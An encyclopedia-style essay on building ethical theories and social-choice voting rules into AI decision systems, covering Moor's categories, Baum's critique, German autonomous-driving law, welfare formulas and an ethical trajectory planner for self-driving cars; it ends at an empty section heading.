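# Building ethical theories and voting rules into AI decision systems

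## What it means to write ethics into a decision algorithm

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research concerned with making machines behave in morally acceptable ways. In one approach, called explicit encoding, a designer writes an ethical theory, or a rule for combining many people's moral judgments, into a system as a stated procedure that other people can read and check. For example, a program might estimate how much each available action would help or harm each person involved, add up the figures and select the action with the highest total. Another program might collect each person's ranking of the options and apply a voting rule to the rankings. The alternative is to train a system on many examples of good conduct until it tends to behave well, which leaves the ethics implicit because no principle is written into the code.

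The theories come from moral philosophy, and the combining rules come mostly from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

### Implicit and explicit ethics

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor classified machines by the role ethics plays in them. An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose operation has moral consequences, even a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* is a machine whose designers built moral considerations into how it works, usually for safety or security. A cash machine, for example, dispenses the right amount and often caps daily withdrawals, but its program contains no representation of honesty. An *explicit ethical agent* contains general principles and applies them to information about a situation to decide what to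 do, even when the principles conflict. A *full ethical agent*, such as a typical adult human, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit agents, since machines may never become full agents and implicit ones are too modest a goal.

*Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song et al., 2025), a survey of the field, compares an explicit agent to a chess program, which holds a representation of the board, determines which moves are legal and computes the next one. Moor had used chess to answer the objection that machines cannot make moral decisions without consciousness or free will. A chess program has neither and still plays well, because it receives adequate information and processes it well, and Moor saw no reason why acceptable moral decisions should need more than that. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since everyone agrees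 on what counts as winning at chess. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) observed in *Why Machine Ethics?* that engineers are very good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but moral behaviour has no clear specification.

Moor's category is also somewhat wider than explicit encoding. Moor allowed that a machine might acquire its ethical knowledge from a large hand-written program, from training a neural network, or from a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate programs by mutation and selection. Explicit encoding requires a principle that an outsider can read, and a trained network might handle moral information skilfully without containing one.

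Writing ethics into a decision algorithm is not always worthwhile. Dennis and Slavkovik argue in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (2018) that an implicit agent is clearly better where one is sufficient, because its developers can evaluate its moral choices while they build it and give assurances about how it will act. An industrial robot does not need to reason about harm if only trained staff can enter the area where it works. Automated cars and assisted-living devices, however, share space with the public, and their designers cannot foresee every situation. Dennis and Slavkovik hold that explicit agency is the only design option in settings that unpredictable or complex.

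Explicit procedures also make a machine's ethical decisions easier to check. Because people often disagree about ethics, Moor doubted that comparing a machine's decisions with human decisions would settle whether the machine was competent. He thought it more credible to ask the machine for its justifications. With an explicit procedure, it is always possible to show the rule, the inputs, and the steps that connect them. This makes a bad rule easier to find but does not ensure that the rule is good.

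### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

A second classification sorts designs by where their ethics comes from during construction. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) divides them into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) calls this the most influential scheme in the field and adopts it.

In a top-down design, the builder translates an ethical theory into a program. The theory might be utilitarianism, the golden rule or Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. As Wallach (2007) explains in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, it defines the control architecture that the system uses to evaluate a course of action. In a bottom-up design, the builder supplies examples or rewards, and the system learns from them. Any theory is left for the learning process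 to discover. Hybrid designs combine the two approaches.

Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a top-down system follows guidelines fixed in advance, so people can anticipate its behaviour. But human moral knowledge is rarely detailed enough to program, and a designer who interprets it may lose or distort part of it. A bottom-up system avoids that translation but needs consistently labelled data, and it may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike those in its training. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) criticised the theories themselves. The principles philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions, or none, and some seem impossible to compute because an action's consequences have no natural end. In *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Allen expected moral machines to be hybrids and described a space of decisions in which duties, consequences and dispositions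 all matter and none is paramount.

Whether a system encodes ethics explicitly or implicitly is a separate question from whether it works top-down or bottom-up. Dennis and Slavkovik describe GenEth, a system in which a learning algorithm uses professional ethicists' judgments about cases to derive a principle for preferring one action to another. The program then applies the principle and can cite it when explaining a decision. Although the principle is learned, anyone can read it, so GenEth counts as explicit encoding. Zhong and colleagues concede that such classification is somewhat subjective, and that one reader may call a system bottom-up while another calls it a hybrid.

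### A short history

Asimov formulated three laws of robotics for stories in the 1940s, and much of the fiction is about the laws conflicting or misfiring. Sustained research began in the 2000s. At a 2005 symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, researchers presented a learning system for informed consent, a mechanised logic of obligation, a neural network for evaluating ethical decisions and a tool for analysing rules through cases. By 2020, Tolmeijer and colleagues had found 48 ethical machines that researchers had built or described in enough detail to build. Meanwhile, between about 2016 and 2018, some researchers turned from philosophers' theories to the public's judgments, and so to social choice. In the best-known system to result, statistical models of people who answered the Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars, vote on new dilemmas. Chatbots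 raise a similar issue, because developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's choices between outputs. Conitzer (2024) asked which people get to give this feedback and how developers should weigh their choices when they conflict. Both lines of work remain active. Since December 2023, specialists in voting and in AI have met at the workshop series Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety (SC4AI), which scheduled a meeting in Paris for February 2026 and plans another in Montréal for February 2027. The more theory-minded researchers have a workshop on Formal Ethical Agents and Robots, which met for the third time in Manchester in November 2026. *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here* (Scallan, 2026) reports that its programme chair, Louise Dennis, recalled only about five people at the first.

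### The shared steps, and one example

Whatever the source of its ethics, a program of this kind lists the options and describes each by its morally relevant features, such as who gains, by how much, and whether anyone breaks a promise. It then evaluates the options and chooses one. Some systems only report a judgment, or remove the unacceptable options and let a person choose from the rest.

The two families of explicit encoding differ in how the program evaluates options. In one, the algorithm is a moral theory, which the program applies to the features of each option. In the other, the algorithm is an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's rankings of the options into one decision or one ranking. An aggregation rule is a mixed case in the previous classification, since the designer writes the rule from the top down but the moral content comes from the bottom up, through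 people's rankings. The SC4AI organisers observe that many methods for aligning AI with human values already aggregate people's preferences, some only implicitly. When the aggregation rule is written down, people can at least debate it.

Describing the options is hard. Dennis and Slavkovik note that work on machine ethics generally assumes, usually without saying so, that the system's reasoning component will receive the complex and sometimes highly nuanced information it needs. If the system misjudges who is in danger, it will make a wrong decision even with a flawless ethical theory.

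Moor, thinking of the failures after Hurricane Katrina, suggested that a machine might one day distribute disaster aid more competently and with less bias than people do. In this example, a relief agency has one delivery of supplies and three ways to split it among 100 people at three sites. The table shows how much each person at a site gains under each option. The numbers are invented, on the assumption that a gain of one unit means the same for everybody.

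| Option | Site 1 (45 people) | Site 2 (25 people) | Site 3 (30 people) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Option A favours the largest site heavily, option C treats everyone alike, and option B lies somewhere between. Reasonable methods will pick different options.

### Outcome-based and duty-based theories

An outcome-based theory, which philosophers call consequentialist, judges an action by its consequences. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill developed the best-known version, utilitarianism, in which the right action is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing, counting everyone equally. To apply such a theory, a program needs an estimate of what each option does to each person and a formula for combining the estimates. The supplies table is already in the right form. Real cases seldom are, so a designer has to decide which consequences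 to count, how far into the future to follow them, and what to measure. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that even when every consequence has a number, adding them up may be inappropriate.

In duty-based ethics, which philosophers call deontology, some actions are required or forbidden whatever their total consequences. Its central figure, Immanuel Kant, held that one must never treat a person merely as a means to an end. To apply a duty-based theory, the program needs a set of rules and a description of the action itself, sometimes including the intention behind it. The supplies table may not contain enough information for this. For example, it has no column recording whether the agency has promised site 3 a particular share, which a duty-based designer needs to know. Engineers would naturally treat a duty as a constraint on the program, either a hard one, which an option must meet to be eligible,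 or a soft one, which may give way to other goals.

Outcome-based and duty-based theories often agree. In an example from Tolmeijer and colleagues, a woman on the subway helps an elderly man whom some teenagers are harassing. Her action is good on an outcome-based theory because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement, and on a duty-based theory because there is a duty to help people in distress. The theories conflict when a forbidden action would produce the better total outcome. A third tradition, virtue ethics, judges actions by what a person of good character would do. Builders of machines have used it less often, partly because it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to have character, and partly because rules are easier to program.

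### Voting terms

An aggregation rule starts from a preference profile, the list of each voter's ranking of the options. If people in the supplies example rank options by their own gain, each of the 45 people at site 1 contributes the ranking A, B, C. They could also rank options by what they think is fair, and the profile might be quite different.

Plurality, the simplest voting rule, picks the option with the most first places and ignores the rest of each ranking. The Borda count uses the whole ranking, giving an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. With three options, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a last place none. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes.

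Voting rules can pick different winners even with only five voters. Suppose three voters rank the options X, Y, Z from best to worst, and two rank them Y, Z, X. Under plurality, X wins with three first places to two. X is also the Condorcet winner, because three of the five voters prefer it to both Y and Z. Under the Borda count, Y wins with 7 points, against 6 for X and 2 for Z. Whether it is a flaw that the Borda count rejects the Condorcet winner here depends on how much weight one gives to the two voters who put X last.

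A Condorcet winner may also not exist. If three voters rank the options X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, then different majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

Scallan reports that, at a tutorial held alongside the Manchester workshop, Marcus Pivato of the Centre d'Économie de la Sorbonne discussed a proposal to treat moral theories, rather than people, as the voters and to combine their rankings by Borda count.

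## Choosing the source: a moral theory, public judgment or the law

Before writing any code, a designer has to decide whose ethics the system will follow, and why the people it affects should accept that choice. The only grounds for adopting a moral theory are the arguments for it. A survey or a vote gets its authority from the people who took part, and a statute from the legislature that passed it.

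### Encoding a theory

A theory applies the same standard to every case, which people often fail to do. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people can give consistently different answers to the same dilemma when it is described differently, and that the order of the dilemmas also affects their answers. A program that scores options by their features is unaffected by the wording. Its choices can also be explained. If the program in the supplies example picks option A because A has the largest total gain, anyone can dispute that reason, whereas a vote for A shows only that people preferred it.

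A theory may also protect minorities. *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) warns that a system that only aggregates preferences may reach outcomes that follow no ethical principle. It proposes writing basic ethical laws as hard constraints. For example, a rule that everyone must gain at least two units excludes option A even if 99 of the 100 people vote for it. But utilitarianism does not offer this protection. It selects A because 45 people gain so much, even though the other 55 gain only one unit each. The need to protect minorities therefore supports only theories with rights or guaranteed minimums.

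The main difficulty is that no theory is generally accepted, and the leading ones imply conclusions that most people reject. As Conitzer and colleagues note, most people think it immoral to take a healthy patient's organs to save two or even five others, although this is the better choice on a simple count of lives. Kant, whose ethics is based on duty, held that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding, and few people accept that. Theories that count lives also conflict with theories based on duty, for example when the only way to save five people is to push someone off a footbridge. Greene and colleagues report that most people feel torn about this case but lean towards the duty not to kill.

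Designers also consider a narrow range of theories. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey which found that Western ethics dominates the design of artificial moral agents at the expense of other traditions. A designer who is unsure which theory is right can divide credence among several, but someone still has to choose which theories to include and how much weight to give each.

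In *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?* (2026), the bioethicist Larry Churchill doubts that better reasoning from principles would be enough. A principle is useful only if one can interpret it in situations that nobody can specify in advance, and Churchill thinks this takes emotion, imagination, memory and habit as well as reasoning. A system with excellent logic might fail to detect that a situation raises an ethical question. This is a fair worry about a program that must be given a list of options, and equally about one that counts votes, since somebody has to notice a question before anyone can vote on it.

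### Asking the public

The argument for aggregating people's judgments has three premises: there is no accepted moral truth to program, society's view is the best available substitute, and combining many judgments removes individual mistakes.

Conitzer and colleagues argue that a system can succeed without dictating one answer where people disagree, such as on whether one may lie to protect a relative. It may be enough to learn how much people value different factors. The designer can then adopt the values of one person or group, combine many people's votes as predicted by models, or use only the values that everyone shares. This argument is more persuasive for lying to protect a relative than for organ harvesting, where most people do agree. There may still be a right answer where people disagree, but many of the people affected will not believe a designer who claims to have found it.

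The main reason to use society's view as the substitute, rather than that of, say, a panel of philosophers, is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, so it is unfair for designers to impose their own views. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) calls this the procedural justification. It does not depend on the public being right, and it is strongest when the people who vote are the people affected, as they could be in the supplies example. The case for using society's view is weaker if that view is supposed to be good as well as fair. Baum quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that large parts of humanity may have "base or evil preferences".

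The claim about mistakes is the most testable of the three. Conitzer and colleagues make it in reply to the objection that a system trained on people's moral judgments can never be better than people. They suggest that such a system may be better than any individual, because idiosyncratic mistakes are "washed out in the aggregate".

Whether voting corrects people's errors depends largely on whether those errors are idiosyncratic. Suppose 101 people choose between two options, one of which is right, and each person independently has a 60% chance of choosing it. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If something misleads everyone, so that each person's chance falls to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. That is far worse than a single voter, and adding more voters makes it worse.

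Averages behave in a similar way. Suppose people rate the need at site 3 on a scale from 0 to 100. News coverage has concentrated on site 1, so everyone rates site 3 too low by the same amount, *b*. Each person also makes an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of the average of *n* ratings is then

*b*² + σ²/*n*.

If *b* is 6 and σ is 20, a single rating is typically off by about 21 points, the average of 100 ratings by 6.3, and the average of 10,000 by 6.0. Asking more people reduces only the part of the error that comes from σ.

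Framing effects suggest that shared errors are common in moral judgment, since a change of wording moves many people in the same direction. A designer can vary the wording between respondents so that the shifts partly cancel, although the midpoint between two framings may also be wrong. Prejudice is harder to deal with. In the lecture slides *Social Choice for Moral AI*, Conitzer repeats that individual errors are "voted out", but also asks how to remove bias, prejudice and confusion from people's judgments, so voting alone is evidently not enough to remove them. The slides include a model in which each person holds a noisy version of one correct moral rule, and the designer works out how many people to question. Such a model is a good guide only where the noise differs from person to person.

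The premises are also hard to reconcile. An error is a departure from the right answer, so a designer who thinks there is no right answer cannot recommend voting as a way to remove errors. Baum similarly argues that anyone who says the wisdom of crowds gives better results needs a standard of "better" that does not come from the crowd, and such a standard is a moral theory. I think the consistent position is that there may be right answers but nobody can prove which they are. Even then, researchers cannot check a crowd's moral judgments against known answers, as they can with its factual estimates.

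### Baum's objection

Baum argues that designers cannot avoid ethical choices by leaving them to society. One proposal for leaving them to society is coherent extrapolated volition, in which a very powerful AI acts on what people would want if they were as intelligent as it is. Baum's objection is that society has no single ethical view, so the result depends on whose views count, how the system identifies them and how it combines them. He calls these decisions standing, measurement and aggregation.

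Designers cannot leave these decisions to the process, because it cannot start until designers have made them. Even a vote on who may vote requires a prior decision about who can take part. In the United States, for example, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

**Standing.** About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and elections exclude them. Excluding them can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the 30 people at site 3 are all children, everyone ranks the options by their own gain, and the agency picks the Condorcet winner. If everybody votes, option B wins, beating A by 55 to 45 and C by 70 to 30. If the children cannot vote, A wins, beating B and C by 45 to 25 each.

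Baum thinks that excluding children may not matter much as long as their parents have standing. Future people are at greater risk, because the living tend to value future events less than present ones. His example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its occupants. Driving faster saves them time but uses more energy and does more harm to almost everyone else. One study he cites found a 13% variation in energy efficiency per mile depending on how the car was programmed. If the car learns only from its occupants, the people who will live with the pollution have no say, and many of them are not yet born.

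The choice of whose values an AI system learns may almost entirely determine how it treats animals. A robot that manages livestock and learns its values from farm managers could continue the present mistreatment of animals or make it worse. If it also learned from the animals, it might treat them better, though this might reduce the food supply. In the extreme case, Baum says, it might conclude that the farm should set them free.

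**Measurement.** Once the designer has decided who counts, the system has to find out what they think. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that records her driving will learn to go quickly, while one that gives her a questionnaire will learn to save energy. Either result could be taken as her true view. Such differences can be enormous. A review of 41 studies of how people value the future found annual discount rates from −6%, at which later gains count for more than present ones, to infinity, at which later gains count for nothing. Much of the variation seems to come from the measurement method.

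Some theorists propose measuring what people would want after careful reflection. But Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's views. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, reasoned carefully and concluded that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. The designer would also have to decide whether people should reflect alone or discuss in a group, and when they should stop.

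None of these methods work for those who cannot answer questions, such as cows and future people. Researchers can observe cows' behaviour or scan their brains, but interpreting the results takes sweeping assumptions. Future people have no behaviour to observe. The system would need living people to act as proxies for them, and the designer would have to choose the proxies.

**Aggregation.** When there is no Condorcet winner, a designer needs another way to choose. Arrow's theorem shows a more general problem, which is that no rule for combining rankings meets every condition on a short list of reasonable ones. Counting how strongly people feel may help, but the system then has to compare strength of feeling between people. Some people also hold values that they refuse to trade for anything. If one person thinks nobody may ever pollute heavily and another thinks nobody may ever restrict how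 people drive, their views conflict and both have infinite strength. Capping that strength lets the system add up the views, but it misrepresents what both people believe.

Giving everyone one vote can let a majority override a minority's interests. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had the opposite problem, because it learned from whoever interacted with it and a small group of persistent users taught it obscenities that many other people did not want. Baum thinks equal votes might have worked better there.

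Baum concludes that a designer cannot abstain from ethics, and that the procedural justification survives only in a weakened form. I find his argument convincing on abstention but less convincing as a reason to prefer a theory, partly because, as he concedes, encoding a theory involves many of the same choices. A utilitarian designer has to decide whether to count future people, animals or sentient AIs, and how to measure their welfare. Baum thinks these decisions can matter more than whether the system uses social choice.

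Aggregation still reduces the designer's influence, even if it does not remove it, and choosing an electorate and a voting rule before anyone knows the result is different from choosing the result. A designer can also try several defensible electorates, surveys and rules. If the same option wins under all of them, the choice between them does not matter in that case. If different options win, as in the example with the children, someone with proper authority should decide who counts, and a legislature has a better claim to that authority than a software company.

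### Law as a source

Law is also evidence that much of ordinary morality can be put into rules, as Greene and colleagues observe. In June 2017, for example, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. If an accident is unavoidable, the rules prohibit distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. They also prohibit offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable under the rules. The commission thought that genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, could not be standardised in a way that was ethically beyond question.

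In 2021 the German parliament added provisions on autonomous vehicles to the Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (2003). Section 1e(2) requires such a vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must take their importance into account, with human life as the highest priority.
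- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weight them further by personal characteristics.

A designer can encode much of this directly, by ranking life above property and leaving age and sex out of the inputs. Other inputs, such as walking speed, might still reveal a person's age. The statute leaves open whether being a passenger is a personal characteristic, and whether a car may endanger one person to save five, though the duty to reduce harm seems to favour saving the five.

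German law limits what a public vote could decide. The Moral Machine survey asked people whom a self-driving car should spare, and the potential victims differed in age and sex. A car that used the answers to favour the young would break the law, no matter how many people wanted the young to be spared.

A 2026 revision of the Act left the clause unchanged. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), changed only the first paragraph of section 1e, so that a vehicle can qualify with a European type approval instead of a German operating permit. Vehicles must still meet the conditions in the second paragraph. The Bundestag passed the revision in March, and the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, consented on May 8.

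Little is known about how the clause works in practice. In *Autonomes Fahren* (May 28, 2026), the German parliament's research service found that manufacturers had not yet introduced autonomous vehicles on a significant scale, although many cities were testing them in public transport.

Law also has weaknesses. Greene and colleagues describe cases in which strictly applying a rule produces an unacceptable result, and others that no rule covers because nobody foresaw the circumstances. Aristotle held that a good judge also needs equity, the ability to correct or supplement the law, but a car cannot consult a judge during an accident. Laws also apply only within their jurisdictions, and legislatures face Baum's problem of standing too, since children, future people and animals do not vote for them.

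### Matching the source to the decision

When a law already covers a decision, the designer should normally start with that law, especially if the system could seriously harm people who never agreed to its use. The law will often exclude some options without determining which of the rest the system should choose.

A moral theory is most useful when those affected cannot vote, or when a majority would gain by neglecting them. For example, a formula can include an animal's suffering, although someone still has to estimate it. A moral theory also suits decisions that need the same stated reason every time.

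Public judgment is better for choosing among options that are all morally acceptable. It works best when the people affected are easy to identify, understand the question and have no shared reason to get it wrong. For example, it is reasonable to ask a town's residents how to weigh equal shares against a larger total.

A system can use all three sources. The relief agency could first remove any split that the law forbids. It could then exclude option A by guaranteeing everyone at least two units, on the theory that basic needs come first. Finally, it could let the 100 people choose between B and C. If each person voted for the option that benefited them more, B would win by 70 to 30.

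## Turning an outcome-based theory into a score to maximise

A relief agency that decides by ethical theory instead of by vote needs a program that scores each way to split its aid and picks the one with the highest score. Picking is trivial, and nearly all the ethical choices are made in deciding how to calculate the score.

### The steps and the formulas

In a formula, deciding who counts means deciding which people the sum runs over. Anyone outside the sum has a weight of exactly zero.

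The designer then chooses what to measure. Hedonistic utilitarians count pleasure and suffering, while preference utilitarians count how far people get what they want. The two views differ over whether to tell a patient a grim diagnosis that she wants to hear but that will only make her miserable. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* tentatively favours the preference view, but acknowledges that it leaves open which beings' preferences count, how to weigh them, and how to compare their strength. Working programs usually measure something simpler, such as units of supplies or the severity of an injury.

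Most actions have several possible outcomes. If *p*(*s* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *s* after action *a*, and *u*ᵢ(*a*, *s*) is the welfare of person *i* in that outcome, then the expected total welfare of the action is

Σₛ *p*(*s* | *a*) Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(*a*, *s*).

The supplies table assumes that every delivery arrives. If the road to site 1 has only a 40% chance of being open, and site 1 gets nothing when the road is closed, the expected totals for A, B and C are 217, 232 and 219, so B scores highest.

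The time horizon determines which consequences enter *u*. A program can stop counting consequences at a fixed date, or it can discount later ones, multiplying welfare *t* years ahead by γᵗ for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a benefit 20 years away counts for about 12% of the same benefit today.

Finally, the designer chooses a welfare function. When the outcomes are certain, three common ones are:

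- total welfare, Σᵢ *u*ᵢ
- maximin, which scores an option by its worst-off person, minᵢ *u*ᵢ
- Nash welfare, the sum of logarithms, Σᵢ ln *u*ᵢ

In the supplies example, each of them picks a different option.

| Option | Total gain | Lowest individual gain | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | **460** | 1 | 98.9 |
| B | 340 | 2 | **117.8** |
| C | 300 | **3** | 109.9 |

A designer who adds up gains treats an extra unit as equally good no matter who gets it. Moving from C to A gives 45 people six more units each and takes two units from each of the other 55, for a net gain of 160 units.

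A designer who uses maximin gives absolute priority to the worst-off. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who meant it for the basic institutions of a society, not for single decisions. Taken literally, maximin ranks C above a split that gives 99 people 100 units each and one person 2.9, which is hard to accept.

Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, gives equal weight to equal proportional increases in anyone's gain. Doubling a person's gain adds ln 2, or about 0.69, whether it goes from 1 to 2 or from 4 to 8. Moving from C to B raises the gains of 70 people by a third, which adds 20.1, and cuts the gains of 30 people by a third, which subtracts 12.2. One defence of this weighting is that fairness requires extra weight for people who gain little. The other is that the ninth unit of supplies does a person less good than the first, so a plain utilitarian who measured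 welfare properly would also use logarithms. A designer should say which defence they rely on, because evidence about how much good supplies do is relevant only to the second.

Nash welfare also depends on what counts as zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an option that leaves one person with no gain comes last however much it helps everyone else. If each of the 100 people already has ten units, and the program scores what they end up with instead of what they gain, the sums become 264.4, 259.3 and 256.5, and option A then wins.

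None of this matters when one option is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone, because the Pareto principle then favours the first. Zhong and colleagues list this principle among those designers have built into systems. It does not help here, since each of the three splits is worse than another for at least one site.

When outcomes are uncertain, the designer must also choose whether to apply the formula before or after averaging over the possible outcomes. Suppose a lottery gives ten units to one of two people at random and nothing to the other, while a split gives each of them four. If the program applies maximin to each person's expected amount, the lottery scores five and the split scores four. If it applies maximin to each outcome and then averages, the lottery scores zero and the split still scores four. The order makes no difference for total welfare, but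 for the other two formulas the designer has to decide whether fairness concerns people's chances or what they finally get.

### Jeremy, an early utilitarian program

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called Jeremy, after Jeremy Bentham, that applies hedonistic act utilitarianism. The user enters each action and names the people it affects. For each person, the user chooses one of five levels of pleasure or displeasure, scored from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable), and one of three levels of likelihood, scored 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two scores, adds the products for everyone affected, and displays the action with the highest total, or several actions if they tie.

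Bentham's own list of factors was longer and, according to Lander University notes on his calculus, included how long a pleasure lasts, how soon it comes, and whether it tends to bring further pleasures or pains. A fuller program would multiply intensity by duration and probability, but Jeremy has no separate entry for duration, so users have to account for it when they estimate the amount.

The scale is also very coarse. Suppose a user of Jeremy enters the supplies example and rates a gain of nine units as very pleasurable and every smaller gain as somewhat pleasurable, all very likely. Option A scores 116, and B and C tie at 80. The cap at 2 is a bigger problem, because the worst thing that can happen to a person, if very likely, scores −1.6, while mild and very likely pleasure for three people scores 2.4. Jeremy would therefore recommend ruining one life to please three people slightly.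 A serious utilitarian would reject that result, which comes from the scale rather than the theory.

Anderson and colleagues thought that an ideal version might follow the theory better than people do, since it would do the arithmetic strictly, be impartial and consider every available action. They still gave up on the theory, citing the familiar objection that it permits violations of individual rights. A better scale would not resolve that objection. They went on to build systems based on several duties. Another utilitarian design from the same period as Jeremy was the Utilibot, a mobile robot project included in the papers of the 2005 machine ethics symposium (AAAI, 2005).

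### A planner that distributes risk in traffic

Jeremy's user supplied every estimate, but a self-driving car has to make its own. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that scores each path the car could take by the risk it creates for everyone nearby.

At each time step, the planner generates many candidate paths and estimates the risk each path poses to each road user. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity and follows the lowest-cost path in the highest level that contains any. A set maximum risk limits this optimisation, because the planner can choose a path above that maximum only when the car has no better option.

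Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, as a probability distribution around the likeliest path. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how sharply the collision would change a person's velocity. For road users 1 and 2, with masses *m* and speeds *v*, colliding at angle α, the change for user 1 is

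Δ*v*₁ = *m*₂ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂) × √(*v*₁² + *v*₂² − 2*v*₁*v*₂ cos α).

If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. The planner converts this figure into harm with the formula

*H* = 1 / (1 + exp(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*₂)),

where *c*₂ depends on the area of impact. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants from American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, using the probability of a serious injury as the yardstick. They left out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender. A road user's risk on a path, *r*ᵢ, is the highest value that probability times harm reaches at any moment.

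For a valid path, the total cost is the sum of costs for risk, comfort and mobility (reaching the destination quickly). If no valid path exists, only risk counts. The risk cost is

*w*₁*B* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*M* − *w*₁*D*,

where the *w*s are weights and the four terms are:

- *B*, the average of everyone's risk, which is the utilitarian part
- *E*, the average difference in risk between two road users, which stands for equality
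- *M*, the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1
- *D*, the sum of *q*ᵢ*r*ᵢ, where *q*ᵢ, from 0 up to but not including 1, is person *i*'s responsibility for the danger

*M* includes a power because the term doesn't account for probability. Without the power, a possible harm of 0.3 would far outweigh risks of a few thousandths. Raising the harm to a higher power shrinks it.

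*D* reduces the weight on people who cause danger, for example by breaking traffic rules. Drivers of motor vehicles always carry a little responsibility, because their mass and speed endanger others. Geisslinger and colleagues intended that the planner should never try to increase a responsible person's risk for its own sake, so they gave *D* the same weight as *B*. But *B* is an average, while *D*, as printed, is a sum. If there are four road users and one has a responsibility of 0.5, the two terms together give that person's risk a weight of 1/4 − 1/2, which is negative, so the planner would improve its score by endangering them. Dividing *D* by the number of road users removes the problem.

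The equality term has a subtler one. In this invented case, a car can pass a cyclist at any of three distances. The risks are in thousandths, and everything else is equal.

| Path | Risk to car occupant | Risk to cyclist | Average (*B*) | Difference (*E*) | *B* + *E* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Close | 1 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Wide | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Very wide | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 1 | 6.5 |

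With equal weights, the planner chooses the very wide path, which more than doubles the occupant's risk without making the cyclist any safer. Philosophers call this levelling down. It does not depend on these particular figures, because when the weights are equal, raising the risk of whoever is safest always lowers the sum of *B* and *E* until that person is no longer the safest. Giving *E* less than half the weight of *B* prevents this.

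Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated scenarios set in towns, countryside and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some were recorded from real traffic and others were made deliberately dangerous. The researchers compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Because most risks were close to zero, they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone compared with the standard one. The ethical planner put the car at about the same risk as the selfish one did, and other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much lower risk. It moved some risk to the car, but reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists by more.

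This is a good result, but the risks come from the same kind of model that the planner uses to minimise risk. The simulated accidents are a more independent check, and in them the harm to third parties was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents. The simulated road users also did not react to the car, so the tests left out responsibility.

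The planner's code is public, and others have built on it. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) modifies its model and focuses on better predicting where road users will go. Poszler's doctoral thesis, *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (2024), develops another decision model for hazardous traffic and lists value-laden terms that still need a technical definition. Geisslinger and colleagues also left the weights and the maximum risk open, hoping that user studies and public debate would settle them, so an outcome-based design can end up relying on public judgment for its most important numbers.

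### What a score can miss

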